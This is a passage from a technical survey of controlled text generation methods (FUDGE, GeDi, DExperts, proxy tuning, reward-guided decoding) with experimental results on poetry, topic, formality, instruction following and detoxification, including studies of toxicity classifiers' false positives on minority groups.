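The source of the training texts matters more, because the base model will write the rest of the text. A predictor trained on human writing estimates how a person would finish the sentence, which may differ from how the model would. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein avoided this problem by training on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2. Nobody had to annotate these texts, because simple rules could label them by checking whether a word appears later or whether a line is in metre.

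Mudgal, Lee and colleagues later gave this choice a theoretical basis in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). The ideal training target for a prefix is the average outcome over all the ways the base model might continue it, but FUDGE uses the outcome of one continuation. They proved that training on single outcomes leads to the same kind of solution as training on the averages, provided the continuations come from the base model and certain technical conditions hold. Single outcomes are still noisy, and when they trained predictors of response length, FUDGE's method gave much noisier estimates than an alternative that trains each prefix's estimate to agree with the estimates one token later.

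### Writing the second line of a couplet

The first experiment tested strict poetic form. For each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the program received the first line of the closing couplet and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, with every second one stressed), rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. A rule-based checker with a pronouncing dictionary tested each line.

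Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement. The metre predictor reads only the prefix. The rhyme predictor also receives the target rhyme sound and the number of syllables left, and the sentence-end predictor receives the number of syllables left. At each step, the program adds the logarithms of all three probabilities to GPT-2's logits.

The 10 million training texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single predictor for the whole task would have had almost nothing to learn from. Separate predictors could learn from ordinary prose, which contains iambic stretches, words with a given rhyme sound and plenty of sentence endings.

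| Method | Lines that passed | Grammaticality (0 to 1) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0% | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task | 21% | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 45% | 0.29 | 333.8 |

Shakespeare's score is a poor measure of his verse because the checker rejects loose rhymes, syllables that a reader is meant to run together, and words missing from its modern dictionary. The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, since both methods were trained on text generated by GPT-2 and FUDGE passed twice as often.

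One successful couplet shows why predictions about the future text help. The first line ended with "I fear", and FUDGE completed the couplet with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." The second line had reached seven syllables with "That's", so adding "clear" next would have rhymed but left the line two syllables short of ten. FUDGE generated "pretty" first, making "clear" the tenth syllable.

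PPLM's score of zero is weaker evidence against gradient steering than it looks, because PPLM was following gradients from classifiers that could barely detect metre or rhyme. Yang and Klein gave PPLM equivalent predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, but these took GPT-2's last hidden layer as input, whereas FUDGE's took the text itself. The metre and rhyme classifiers were very poor, and Yang and Klein suspect that a small classifier cannot easily extract this information from the last layer.

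FUDGE still failed on more than half of the couplets. Most failures involved the rhyme or the requirement to end a sentence on the tenth syllable, and FUDGE sometimes put several punctuation marks in a row at the end of a line. Hard rules like those in Hafez could have produced a passing line every time, but they work only where a program can check them word by word.

### Staying on topic

For topic control, Yang and Klein reused the word lists, openings and sample size of the PPLM experiment and generated texts of 80 tokens. Given a prefix and a word, their predictor estimates the probability that the word will appear in the rest of the text, including the candidate token.

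Adding the logarithms of these probabilities for every listed word would ask for a text that contains the entire list. A passage about space needs only a few of the 18 space words. Yang and Klein therefore imagine picking λ words at random from a list of N and requiring only those. On average, this adds the following to a candidate's logit:

(λ / N) · Σⱼ log P(wⱼ appears | x₁…xₜ)

They set λ to 4 after trying several values on a separate list of fantasy words. Higher values give stronger control and rougher text. Raising λ from 2 to 8 increased their automatic measure of topic control from 0.49 to 0.76 but also increased perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5.

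The sum is higher for any token that makes a listed word more likely to appear later, even if the token itself is not on the list. With the space list, FUDGE generated the phrase "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" is not on the list, but it makes "Earth", which is on the list, more likely to follow.

Crowdworkers compared FUDGE's texts with those of each other method in pairs, judging topic and fluency as in the PPLM study.

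| Compared with FUDGE | On topic: other method | On topic: FUDGE | Fluency: other method | Fluency: FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 24% | 76% | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

FUDGE won every comparison on both measures, and workers found its texts slightly more fluent than those of unsteered GPT-2. It was also much faster than PPLM because it computes no gradients. On the same hardware, FUDGE produced the full set of texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

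FUDGE's lead over PPLM was smaller on the automatic measure. Yang and Klein paired each listed word with the word closest to it in usage, hid this second list from every method and counted how many of its words appeared in the generated texts. FUDGE's texts contained 0.59 different hidden words on average, PPLM's 0.48 and unsteered GPT-2's 0.22. The difference between FUDGE and PPLM was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

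### Why this reweighting worked

Dathathri and colleagues had concluded from their PPLM experiments that changing activations is more effective than reweighting output probabilities. FUDGE, which reweights output probabilities, beat PPLM on the topic task from the PPLM paper, so their conclusion does not hold in general.

The two methods used different attribute models, so the experiment does not show that reweighting is inherently better. FUDGE used a predictor trained on 10 million texts, while PPLM used an untrained word list. The lack of reranking is a less serious confound. Yang and Klein evaluated both methods without it, and in PPLM's original trial it had added less than five percentage points to the topic score, which would not close the 29-point gap.

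Weighted decoding had used the same level of access as FUDGE but with much worse results, partly because it gave listed words such a large bonus. Yang and Klein's version added 4 to the logit of every listed word at every step, which multiplies a word's odds by about 55. Its texts were on topic about as often as PPLM's, but many got stuck in loops, and one text about politics repeated the word "imports" until it reached the length limit.

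FUDGE's bonus is smaller and depends on the context. Suppose the predictor gives "galaxy" a 1% chance of appearing later, and choosing "galaxy" now would raise this to 100%. With 18 words on the list and λ = 4, that word's term adds about 1 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. The gain is smaller if the text so far already makes a mention of galaxies likely. FUDGE spreads its steering over the many tokens that lead to the topic instead of forcing in a few words.

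FUDGE also trains its classifier differently, to predict what a partial text will become. Dathathri and colleagues' weighted decoding for sentiment already used FUDGE's formula, but it did no better than unsteered GPT-2. Its classifier had learned from complete sentences, so its scores for fragments were a poor guide to how they would end. Jin and colleagues make the more general point that off-the-shelf classifiers are unsuitable because predicting what a text will become is a different task from judging a finished one.

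Prefix training is therefore the most likely reason that the same formula failed in 2019 and worked in 2021. This is unproven, because Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on sentiment or train the same classifier with and without prefixes.

### Making translations more formal

The third experiment tested whether FUDGE could change a text's style without changing its meaning. The base model translated transcripts of casual Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE had to make the English more formal. Its predictor was trained on English sentences about entertainment and music that people had labelled formal or informal. A separate classifier, trained on sentences about family and relationships, then scored the translations' formality from 0 to 1.

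Yang and Klein measured accuracy with BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a translation shares with reference translations. They tested the translation model before and after fine-tuning it on the conversations.

| Method | BLEU (original model) | BLEU (fine-tuned model) | Formality (original model) | Formality (fine-tuned model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 16.98 | 22.03 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
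| FUDGE | 17.96 | 22.18 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Translation, then a style-transfer model | 7.87 | 9.63 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

FUDGE made the translations slightly more formal without lowering BLEU. Rewriting each translation with a style-transfer model achieved nearly perfect formality but cut BLEU by more than half, because the rewritten sentences no longer meant the same thing. PPLM was hard to adapt to this task. Yang and Klein's version scored 21.94 for BLEU and 0.40 for formality on the fine-tuned model, which is no improvement.

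Many of FUDGE's changes were minor, such as corrected punctuation and capital letters. In a better example, it turned "Ah, in my, in England, for example" into "Ah, in England, for example". Greedy decoding probably kept the gains small. As with "want" and "prefer", the output changes only where the predictor's scores outweigh the base model's probabilities, and Yang and Klein did not increase the steering strength.

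Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, blame the training data instead. FUDGE's formality predictor learned from sentences written by people, but its output is multiplied by the translation model's own probabilities. Meng and colleagues argue that multiplying probabilities estimated from two different distributions is not rigorous. Their own method, NADO, trains its predictor on 80,000 translations sampled from the base model. On the original translation model, NADO scored 20.84 for BLEU and 0.54 for formality, compared with FUDGE's 17.96 and 0.51.

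The gain in BLEU is large, but the source of the training texts was not the only change. NADO's predictor also reads the Spanish sentence, and its training translations come from the same conversations as the test. The objection about the source of the training texts does not apply to FUDGE's poetry and topic predictors, which learned from GPT-2's own output.

### Combining predictors

The couplet experiment combined three predictors by adding their log-probabilities. This is correct if, given the text so far, the attributes are independent:

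P(a, b | x₁…xₜ) = P(a | x₁…xₜ) · P(b | x₁…xₜ)

Metre, rhyme and sentence endings nearly meet this condition. Related attributes do not, so the sum counts the same evidence more than once. In an extreme case, using two identical formality predictors in the "Do you" example raises the probability of "prefer" from 30% to 61%, the same as doubling the strength, although the user has asked for nothing new. Words on a topic list are related more weakly. For example, a text that mentions a galaxy is also more likely to mention a planet. Yang and Klein acknowledge that the assumption may be imperfect there.

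Attributes can also compete for the same few tokens. Goel and Maladkar asked for restaurant descriptions with a given type of venue, area and cuisine, and gave each predictor its own weight:

| Weights for venue, area and cuisine | Right venue | Right area | Right cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 79% | 26% | 36% |
| 8, 6, 1 | 55% | 60% | 36% |
| 8, 6, 6 | 60% | 52% | 52% |

Raising the weight on area more than doubled its success rate but lowered the rate for venue by 24 points. No setting reliably got all three attributes right. The percentages are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a small sample, so differences of a few points mean little.

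The same experiments show how much FUDGE depends on its implementation. Goel and Maladkar's version succeeded in 41.8% of texts when controlling one attribute at a time. Li and colleagues' Diffusion-LM paper had reported 69.9% for FUDGE on this task, but gave few details of how they had built it. Goel and Maladkar trained on only a few prefixes of each text to save computation, and their predictors for venue and cuisine were right only 62% and 65% of the time on test data. Tuning the strength separately for each attribute raised the overall result to 48%. These results reflect weak predictors and tight pruning more than the method as Yang and Klein designed it.

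Steering a chat model towards helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer, so Mudgal and colleagues added a length predictor with a negative weight. This kept the length close to the original but lost some of the improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness. In this test, the predictors chose between sampled blocks of text instead of single tokens. They could change the predictors' weights at any time without further training, whereas a fine-tuned model would need retraining for each new balance between these goals.

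### Access and data requirements

FUDGE needs access to the base model's logits, but not to its weights, activations or gradients. Text-only access is not enough, so Jin and colleagues could use FUDGE with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, but not with GPT-4.

Yang and Klein also require the predictor to use the same tokenizer as the base model, so that a user can move the predictor to a larger model with that tokenizer. In practice, a shared tokenizer is convenient but not necessary. Jin and colleagues paired Qwen with a predictor built on ModernBERT, and Goel and Maladkar paired GPT-2 with a small version of BERT. These models split text differently, so the program has to convert each candidate prefix back into text before the predictor can read it, which adds work but requires no further access to the base model.

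FUDGE also needs labelled data, which is easier to get for some attributes than others. A rule can label any number of generated texts for metre or the presence of a word, but formality requires human judgements or an existing dataset. Every new attribute needs its own predictor, whereas PPLM's word lists have the advantage of needing no training.

Jin and colleagues show that a small predictor can steer a model about 200 times the size of the GPT-2 that Yang and Klein used. To build a conversation partner for beginners in Japanese, they trained the predictor to estimate a sentence's difficulty level from its opening words. Six university students held a six-turn conversation with each version of the chatbot. The students understood 83.3% of the replies with FUDGE and 39.4% when a simple prompt stated their level. They rated the replies 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness with FUDGE and 5.7 with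 the simple prompt. Six students are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. The method differed slightly from the original FUDGE because it took a weighted average of the model's logits and the predictor's. The predictor had 80% of the weight, and fluency fell sharply when its weight exceeded 90%.

### Errors in the predictor

Yang and Klein state that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the attribute. The predictor only approximates P(a | x₁…xₜ), and the best token may not be among the 200 that the program considers.

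Small errors can add up over a long text. Meng and colleagues proved a bound for predictors whose estimates are always within a factor δ of the truth. For a text of L tokens, the KL divergence between the ideal distribution over texts and the one steering produces is less than (2L + 2) · ln δ. If every estimate is within 10% of the truth, the bound is about 4 for 20 tokens and 15 for 80. These are worst cases, and actual errors may partly cancel.

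The bound is much tighter if the predictions are consistent from one step to the next. In the "Do you" example, the estimates for the three continuations average 0.30 when weighted by the base probabilities, so a consistent predictor would also give 0.30 for "Do you". If this holds at every step, the bound falls to 2 · ln δ, or about 0.19, regardless of the text's length. Unlike FUDGE, NADO enforces this consistency during training by penalising predictions that violate it.

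Rare attributes cause a different problem, which *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) analyses for chemistry. The base model writes the ingredients of a reaction as a string of characters, one token at a time, and a FUDGE-style predictor steers it towards a chosen type of reaction. To change the model's first choice, the predictor has to favour the wanted token over that choice by a larger factor than the model favours that choice over the wanted token. In the "Do you" example, the required factor was six.

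Learning such a large difference requires examples that are very rare. The predictor has to estimate how often the attribute follows the language model's most likely token, and it can learn this only from texts in which the attribute did follow that token. In a simplified model with one prefix and two possible tokens, Laabid and Garg calculate that about ten such examples are necessary. If 5% of the texts that begin with the prefix have the attribute, and 5% of those continue with the most likely token, getting ten examples would require about 4,000 texts that begin with the prefix.

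To solve this, they add training examples in which a random token replaces the last token of a prefix, so that the predictor learns how much one token can matter. They also add a penalty whenever the combined score from the model and the predictor for the correct token does not exceed the combined score for the model's most probable alternative by a set margin. A planning program found complete routes to 78.4% of 190 target molecules when guided towards reaction types that chemists had specified, compared with 16.8% without guidance.

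That increase measures the benefit of guidance as a whole, not just the margin. The calculation also treats each prefix separately, whereas a neural predictor can apply what it learns from one prefix to similar ones. Predicting formality in English, where formal and informal examples are both plentiful, should need far less data per prefix than predicting a rare chemical reaction.

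## Steering with auxiliary models and learned values (2020–2026)

FUDGE's predictor scores candidate tokens one at a time. A language model can score them with less computation, because one pass over the prefix gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020, researchers began steering large language models with small ones. Later they also replaced the attribute with a reward, a number that measures how good a finished reply is.

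### GeDi: one small model, two control codes

Krause and colleagues built GeDi at Salesforce, which had also produced CTRL. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters on texts that each began with a control code, such as positive or negative. During generation, the program runs this small model twice on the same prefix, once with the wanted code c and once with the opposite code c̄. Bayes' rule turns the two results into a classifier:

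P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by this value raised to a power ω. This is FUDGE's rule with adjustable strength, but two passes of the small model score the whole vocabulary. Krause and colleagues estimate that a classifier scoring one candidate at a time would need about 10,000 times as much computation.

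Suppose "The film was" is equally likely under both codes, and the small model gives "superb" a probability of 20% under the positive code and 2% under the negative one. The classifier's value for "superb" is 0.20/0.22, or 91%. For "long", probabilities of 10% and 15% give 40%. A word like "cinematic", which is common in all film reviews, gets a neutral 50% if it is equally likely under both codes.

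The contrast therefore cancels whatever the two classes have in common. Krause and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on film reviews tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text by itself. When they used the same model to guide GPT-2, they could control the tone of book passages without this side effect.

With the plain formula, the product of many probabilities pushes the classifier towards 0 or 1 as the text grows, so GeDi divides the log-probabilities by the text's length. It also removes tokens with a low class probability. Because of these changes, GeDi no longer samples exactly from p(x|a). It is still fast, taking 0.095 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, about 1.6 times as long as the unsteered model.

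### DExperts: adding a difference in logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left out the classifier. They fine-tuned one small language model on text with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. The program adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the steering strength. This is the same as multiplying each base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling.

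In the film example, suppose the expert's logit is 2 higher than the anti-expert's for "superb", 3 lower for "dull" and equal for "long". At α = 1, "superb" rises from 9.0% to 49.5%, the same probability as "long", and "dull" falls from 24.5% to 0.9%.

GeDi's steering fades once a text clearly has the attribute, because its multiplier is a probability and approaches 1 for most tokens. DExperts applies the ratio P⁺/P⁻, which has no upper limit, at every step, even when the text already has the attribute. To protect fluency, it truncates the base model's distribution before adding the difference in logits.

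For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained the two models on about 4,000 film reviews each and used them to steer GPT-2 Large. The hardest test used prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued negatively. An automatic classifier rated 36.4% of DExperts' continuations as positive, compared with 26.8% for GeDi and 8.7% for PPLM. Text generated by the positive expert alone was rated positive more often on these prompts (43.8%), but less often than DExperts' text on neutral prompts (79.8% against 94.5%), and it had higher perplexity (64.3 against 45.8).

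### Proxy tuning

The difference between two small models can represent more than a sentiment. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used it to transfer the effect of instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a plain language model into a chat assistant. Their expert was the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (7B), their anti-expert was the same model before that training, and they steered the untuned 70B model:

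logits = s(70B) + [s(7B chat) − s(7B)]

The terms can also be grouped as s(7B chat) + [s(70B) − s(7B)], a small assistant plus the benefits of larger-scale training.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
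| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, open answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed, on average, 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model. That average includes only 53% for arithmetic and more than 100% for open answers, where proxy tuning beat the chat model. By the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so the large model adds only about 12 percentage points.

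Proxy tuning barely helped with programming. A 7B model trained on code solved 68.9% of problems within ten attempts on one benchmark. Proxy tuning with that model as the expert reached 65.7% on the 13B base model and 70.7% on the 70B. Training the 70B model directly reached 89.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general training adds little once a model has been specialised. Proxy tuning seems to transfer style, format and willingness to follow instructions better than skills.

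The method requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining predictions over bytes, the basic units of stored text, instead of tokens. This allowed a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo 2 1B to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different model family. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model and the small tuned model alone.

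### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel returned to scoring candidates individually in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, but made it cheaper. Their method, RAD, uses a small GPT-2 fine-tuned to output a reward between 0 and 1 for how far a text has the attribute. For the k most likely tokens, the program computes

softmax(z + βρ)

where ρ contains the reward for the text with each candidate added, and β sets the strength.

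A reward model that processes text only from left to right needs less computation, because the program can cache its results for earlier tokens and process only the candidate. A model that processes text in both directions has to process the whole text again for each candidate. With k candidates at each step and a text of m tokens, caching reduces the work from the order of km² token computations to km. For 20 candidates and 100 tokens, that is roughly 2,000 instead of 200,000.

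Deng and Raffel label the training prefixes as FUDGE does, but give longer ones more weight. They also calculated each method's computing cost relative to unsteered generation:

| Method | Cost when steering GPT-2 Large | Cost when steering LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| RAD | 3.4× | 1.03× |

With a large base model, the auxiliary models add almost no computation in relative terms because they stay the same size. These figures measure computation, not time. Deng and Raffel note that RAD must also store results for every candidate, which uses memory and reduces the number of texts a graphics card can generate at once.

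### Controlled Decoding: reward with a KL penalty

RAD adds the reward itself to the logit, whereas Bayes' rule would add the logarithm of a probability. Mudgal and colleagues at Google showed what problem a rule like RAD's solves. They start with a reward for the finished reply and define the value of a prefix, V, as the average reward if the base model writes the rest. The steered model should choose tokens that raise this value without departing too far from the base model. At each step, it maximises

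J = λA − D

A, the advantage, is the expected increase in V from sampling the next token from the steered distribution instead of the base one. D is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and λ sets how much divergence a given gain in reward is worth. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this problem has exactly one solution:

π(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · exp(λ V(x₁…xₜ))

Controlled Decoding adds λV to each token's logit. If the reward is 1 for a formal text and 0 for any other, V is the probability that the finished text will be formal, which is what FUDGE's predictor estimates. A FUDGE predictor can therefore serve as a value function, although FUDGE multiplies the base probability by V and Controlled Decoding multiplies it by e^(λV).

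This difference matters when the steering is strong. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Controlled Decoding does not generally maximise reward minus KL divergence over a whole reply. The exact solution multiplies each token's probability by the average of e^(λr) over the base model's continuations, where r is the reward of the finished reply. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this multiplier is 1 − V + V·e^λ, where V is the probability that the base model's continuation earns a reward of 1.

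The table applies both rules to the earlier "Do you" example, in which the chances of a formal result were 0.2 after "want", 0.3 after "need" and 0.9 after "prefer".

| Next token | Base model | Controlled Decoding, λ = 2 | Exact solution, λ = 2 | Controlled Decoding, λ = 10 | Exact solution, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 60% | 44% | 47% | 0.5% | 40% |
| need | 30% | 27% | 30% | 0.7% | 30% |
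| prefer | 10% | 30% | 23% | 98.7% | 30% |

At λ = 10, the exact solution gives the same 40%, 30% and 30% as FUDGE. Reward maximisation thus approaches Bayes' rule when the reward far outweighs the penalty. Controlled Decoding almost eliminates "want", because V is estimated as if the unsteered base model would write the rest of the text. But the program will steer the later tokens too, so a question starting "Do you want" could still end up formal. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than one for the whole reply.

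Q♯ learns the distribution of rewards instead of only its average. It also trains on prefixes from the steered model, because steering leads to prefixes that the base model would rarely write, and an ordinary value function may be inaccurate on them. On school mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy than Controlled Decoding with a smaller KL divergence. In their experiments, a value model with 1 billion parameters could guide a language model with 70 billion.

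In another of their tests, the model had to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training taught it to pick one of the d branches at random and follow it, so it succeeded only 1/d of the time. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding, which both steer the model with a learned value, raised accuracy to nearly 100%. The tested methods that updated the model's weights, including the standard reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, did not stop it from guessing.

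### Choosing tokens or blocks

In Mudgal and colleagues' own experiments on making a chat model more helpful and harmless, token-by-token steering offered little improvement over the other methods. A blockwise version worked much better. Here, the base model generates K blocks of up to 32 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse balance between reward and KL divergence.

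The value function was part of the problem. About 63% of the time, it correctly predicted which of two finished replies people preferred, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model. Small errors may do more harm when the program compares single tokens, whose values are often close, than when it compares blocks that the base model has already made fluent.

For helpfulness, neither version matched best-of-K sampling, which generates K complete replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reply length, blockwise steering with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-K with K = 50. Blockwise steering also worked without retraining when Mudgal and colleagues swapped the base model for a different model from Google's PaLM 2 family.

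### Reward-guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Many later methods use the same rule, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes in a general form:

score(xₜ) = log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) + w · r(x₁…xₜ)

They differ mainly in how they obtain r. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), the reward model is a small language model whose log-probability for each token is the reward, so one pass scores the whole vocabulary, as in GeDi. In *LLMdoctor* (2026), a small "doctor" model guides a large frozen "patient". The doctor is trained on differences in the patient's behaviour on examples of human preferences, which give a reward for each token instead of one for the whole reply.

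Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several sources of reward on the open-weight models Qwen3 and Llama 3 in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. The table shows their results when they steered every token, for 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The scores come from a separate reward model, and higher is better.

| Source of the reward | Harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B | Instructions, Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B | Instructions, Llama-3.2-1B |
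|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 | −21.17 | −17.96 |
| Reward model for finished replies (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 | −17.34 | −18.05 |
| Looking several tokens ahead (Transfer Q*) | −4.52 | −2.94 | −18.38 | −18.72 |
| Value model, same target for every prefix | 12.99 | 3.13 | −6.37 | −12.43 |
| Value model, target for the average only | 16.25 | 5.53 | −3.78 | −8.52 |

Applying a reward model meant for finished replies to unfinished text made Qwen3's answers to ordinary instructions much worse, while both value models trained on unfinished text improved them. This supports the earlier explanation for FUDGE's success, that a predictor must learn from unfinished text. However, the reward models and value models also differed in their training data, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning from unfinished text.

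The best value model had the loosest training target, which required only that its predictions for a reply's prefixes average to the final reward. Individual prefixes could therefore have very different values. Hu and colleagues argue that giving every prefix the same target makes the predictions nearly uniform. However, Mudgal and colleagues' proof suggests that the shared target should work if the training replies come from the base model. Hu and colleagues used existing datasets instead, so their result does not contradict the proof.

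Their main finding was that a program need not steer every token. Their method, SIA, steers only where the base model is uncertain, which it measures by the entropy of the next-token distribution:

E = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models. The film example has an entropy of 0.83 with natural logarithms, so SIA would leave that token to the base model. For nearly all the models tested, steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best scores, and steering more could reduce quality. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random was less effective.

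With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, the untuned Qwen3 models matched or exceeded their official instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. The untuned Llama 3 models caught up with theirs in handling harmful requests but not in helpfulness or truthfulness, which the researchers attribute to less fluent base models. These comparisons rely on scores from a reward model in the same series as the one that supplied the training signal, so the two may share biases, although GPT-4o as a second judge gave similar relative results.

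The computation per token now depends on how often the program runs the value model. In most of these tests, the value model was as large as the base model, so the 3% overhead in RAD's calculation does not apply. Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. In other tests, a 4B value model successfully guided 8B and 14B Qwen3 models.

Storing earlier computations also saves work when a program chooses between longer steps, such as sentences. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares reprocessing the text at every step with carrying the stored results forward. For a prompt of length |x|, a reply of length T, N steps and K candidates per step, carrying the results forward reduces the computation from the order of K(|x|N + NT) to the order of |x| + KT. With a 200-token prompt and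 a 1,000-token reply in 20 steps with eight candidates each, these formulas give 192,000 and 8,200, or about 23 times less computation.

The reward need not measure quality or safety. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, reward tokens that lead to new ideas when a model generates several solutions to the same problem. A small network learns during generation to predict the model's final-layer activations from those of its first layer, and it makes larger errors on unfamiliar content. The program converts its predictions into logits and computes

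z_new = z + β(z − z_pred)

This method has the same form as DExperts, with the base model also serving as the expert and the predictions serving as the anti-expert. It increased the chance that at least one of several solutions was correct, with less than 5% overhead. Unlike the other methods in this section, it requires white-box access, because the small network takes activations as input.

### Detoxification as a test case

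Researchers have compared how well many of these methods reduce toxic text, usually with the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). To build it, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a large collection of English web pages with Perspective API, a Google service that estimates the probability that readers would find a comment toxic. They selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and cut each one in half, giving about 100,000 prompts averaging 12 tokens.

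The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. One measure is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. The other is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both depend on the most toxic continuation, so they give much higher figures than the rate of toxicity in individual texts. With the smallest GPT-2, 48% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Banning a list of offensive words only lowered this to 43%.

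Liu and colleagues used 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts to compare DExperts with other methods on GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Average highest score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

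DExperts reduced toxicity most, with much lower perplexity than GeDi. When trained on only about 650 toxic comments, less than 0.4% of the original set, it did about as well as GeDi. DExperts also lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on a small version of GPT-3, although OpenAI's service revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. RAD later achieved a lower average maximum toxicity score than any other method in its comparison.

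PPLM had almost no effect in this table, but Gehman and colleagues found that it reduced the rate for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 17%. The two studies used different sizes of GPT-2 and different classifiers. PPLM was also so slow that Gehman and colleagues generated only ten continuations per prompt with it instead of 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, the smaller sample alone would lower a rate of 48% to about 23%. Prompts vary in risk, so the true effect is smaller, but it still biased the comparison in PPLM's favor.

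Human judges also preferred DExperts, but by a smaller margin. In pairs of continuations, they chose its text as less toxic than GPT-2's 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and found both equally fluent. The margin was smaller partly because the study compared individual continuations of non-toxic prompts, most of which are harmless with or without steering.

### False positives and minority groups

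Two studies in 2021 questioned what the automatic scores measured. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) combined PPLM with a filter that removed toxic documents from the training data and another that rejected toxic outputs. The combination reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 1%.

Human raters agreed that the methods they evaluated reduced toxicity. But they judged most of the texts that still had toxicity scores above 0.75 after strong detoxification to be harmless. Many of these false positives mentioned an identity group. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Further reductions in the score could therefore come from fewer mentions of gay people rather than less abuse.

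Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and affected African-American English more than White-Aligned English. These results come from retraining, so they do not directly measure the effects of steering.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how steering affects perplexity on African-American English, White-Aligned English and tweets that mention minority identities. To compare the two dialects, they used pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the identity tweets. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. This ratio approached 400 as they increased GeDi's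 strength.

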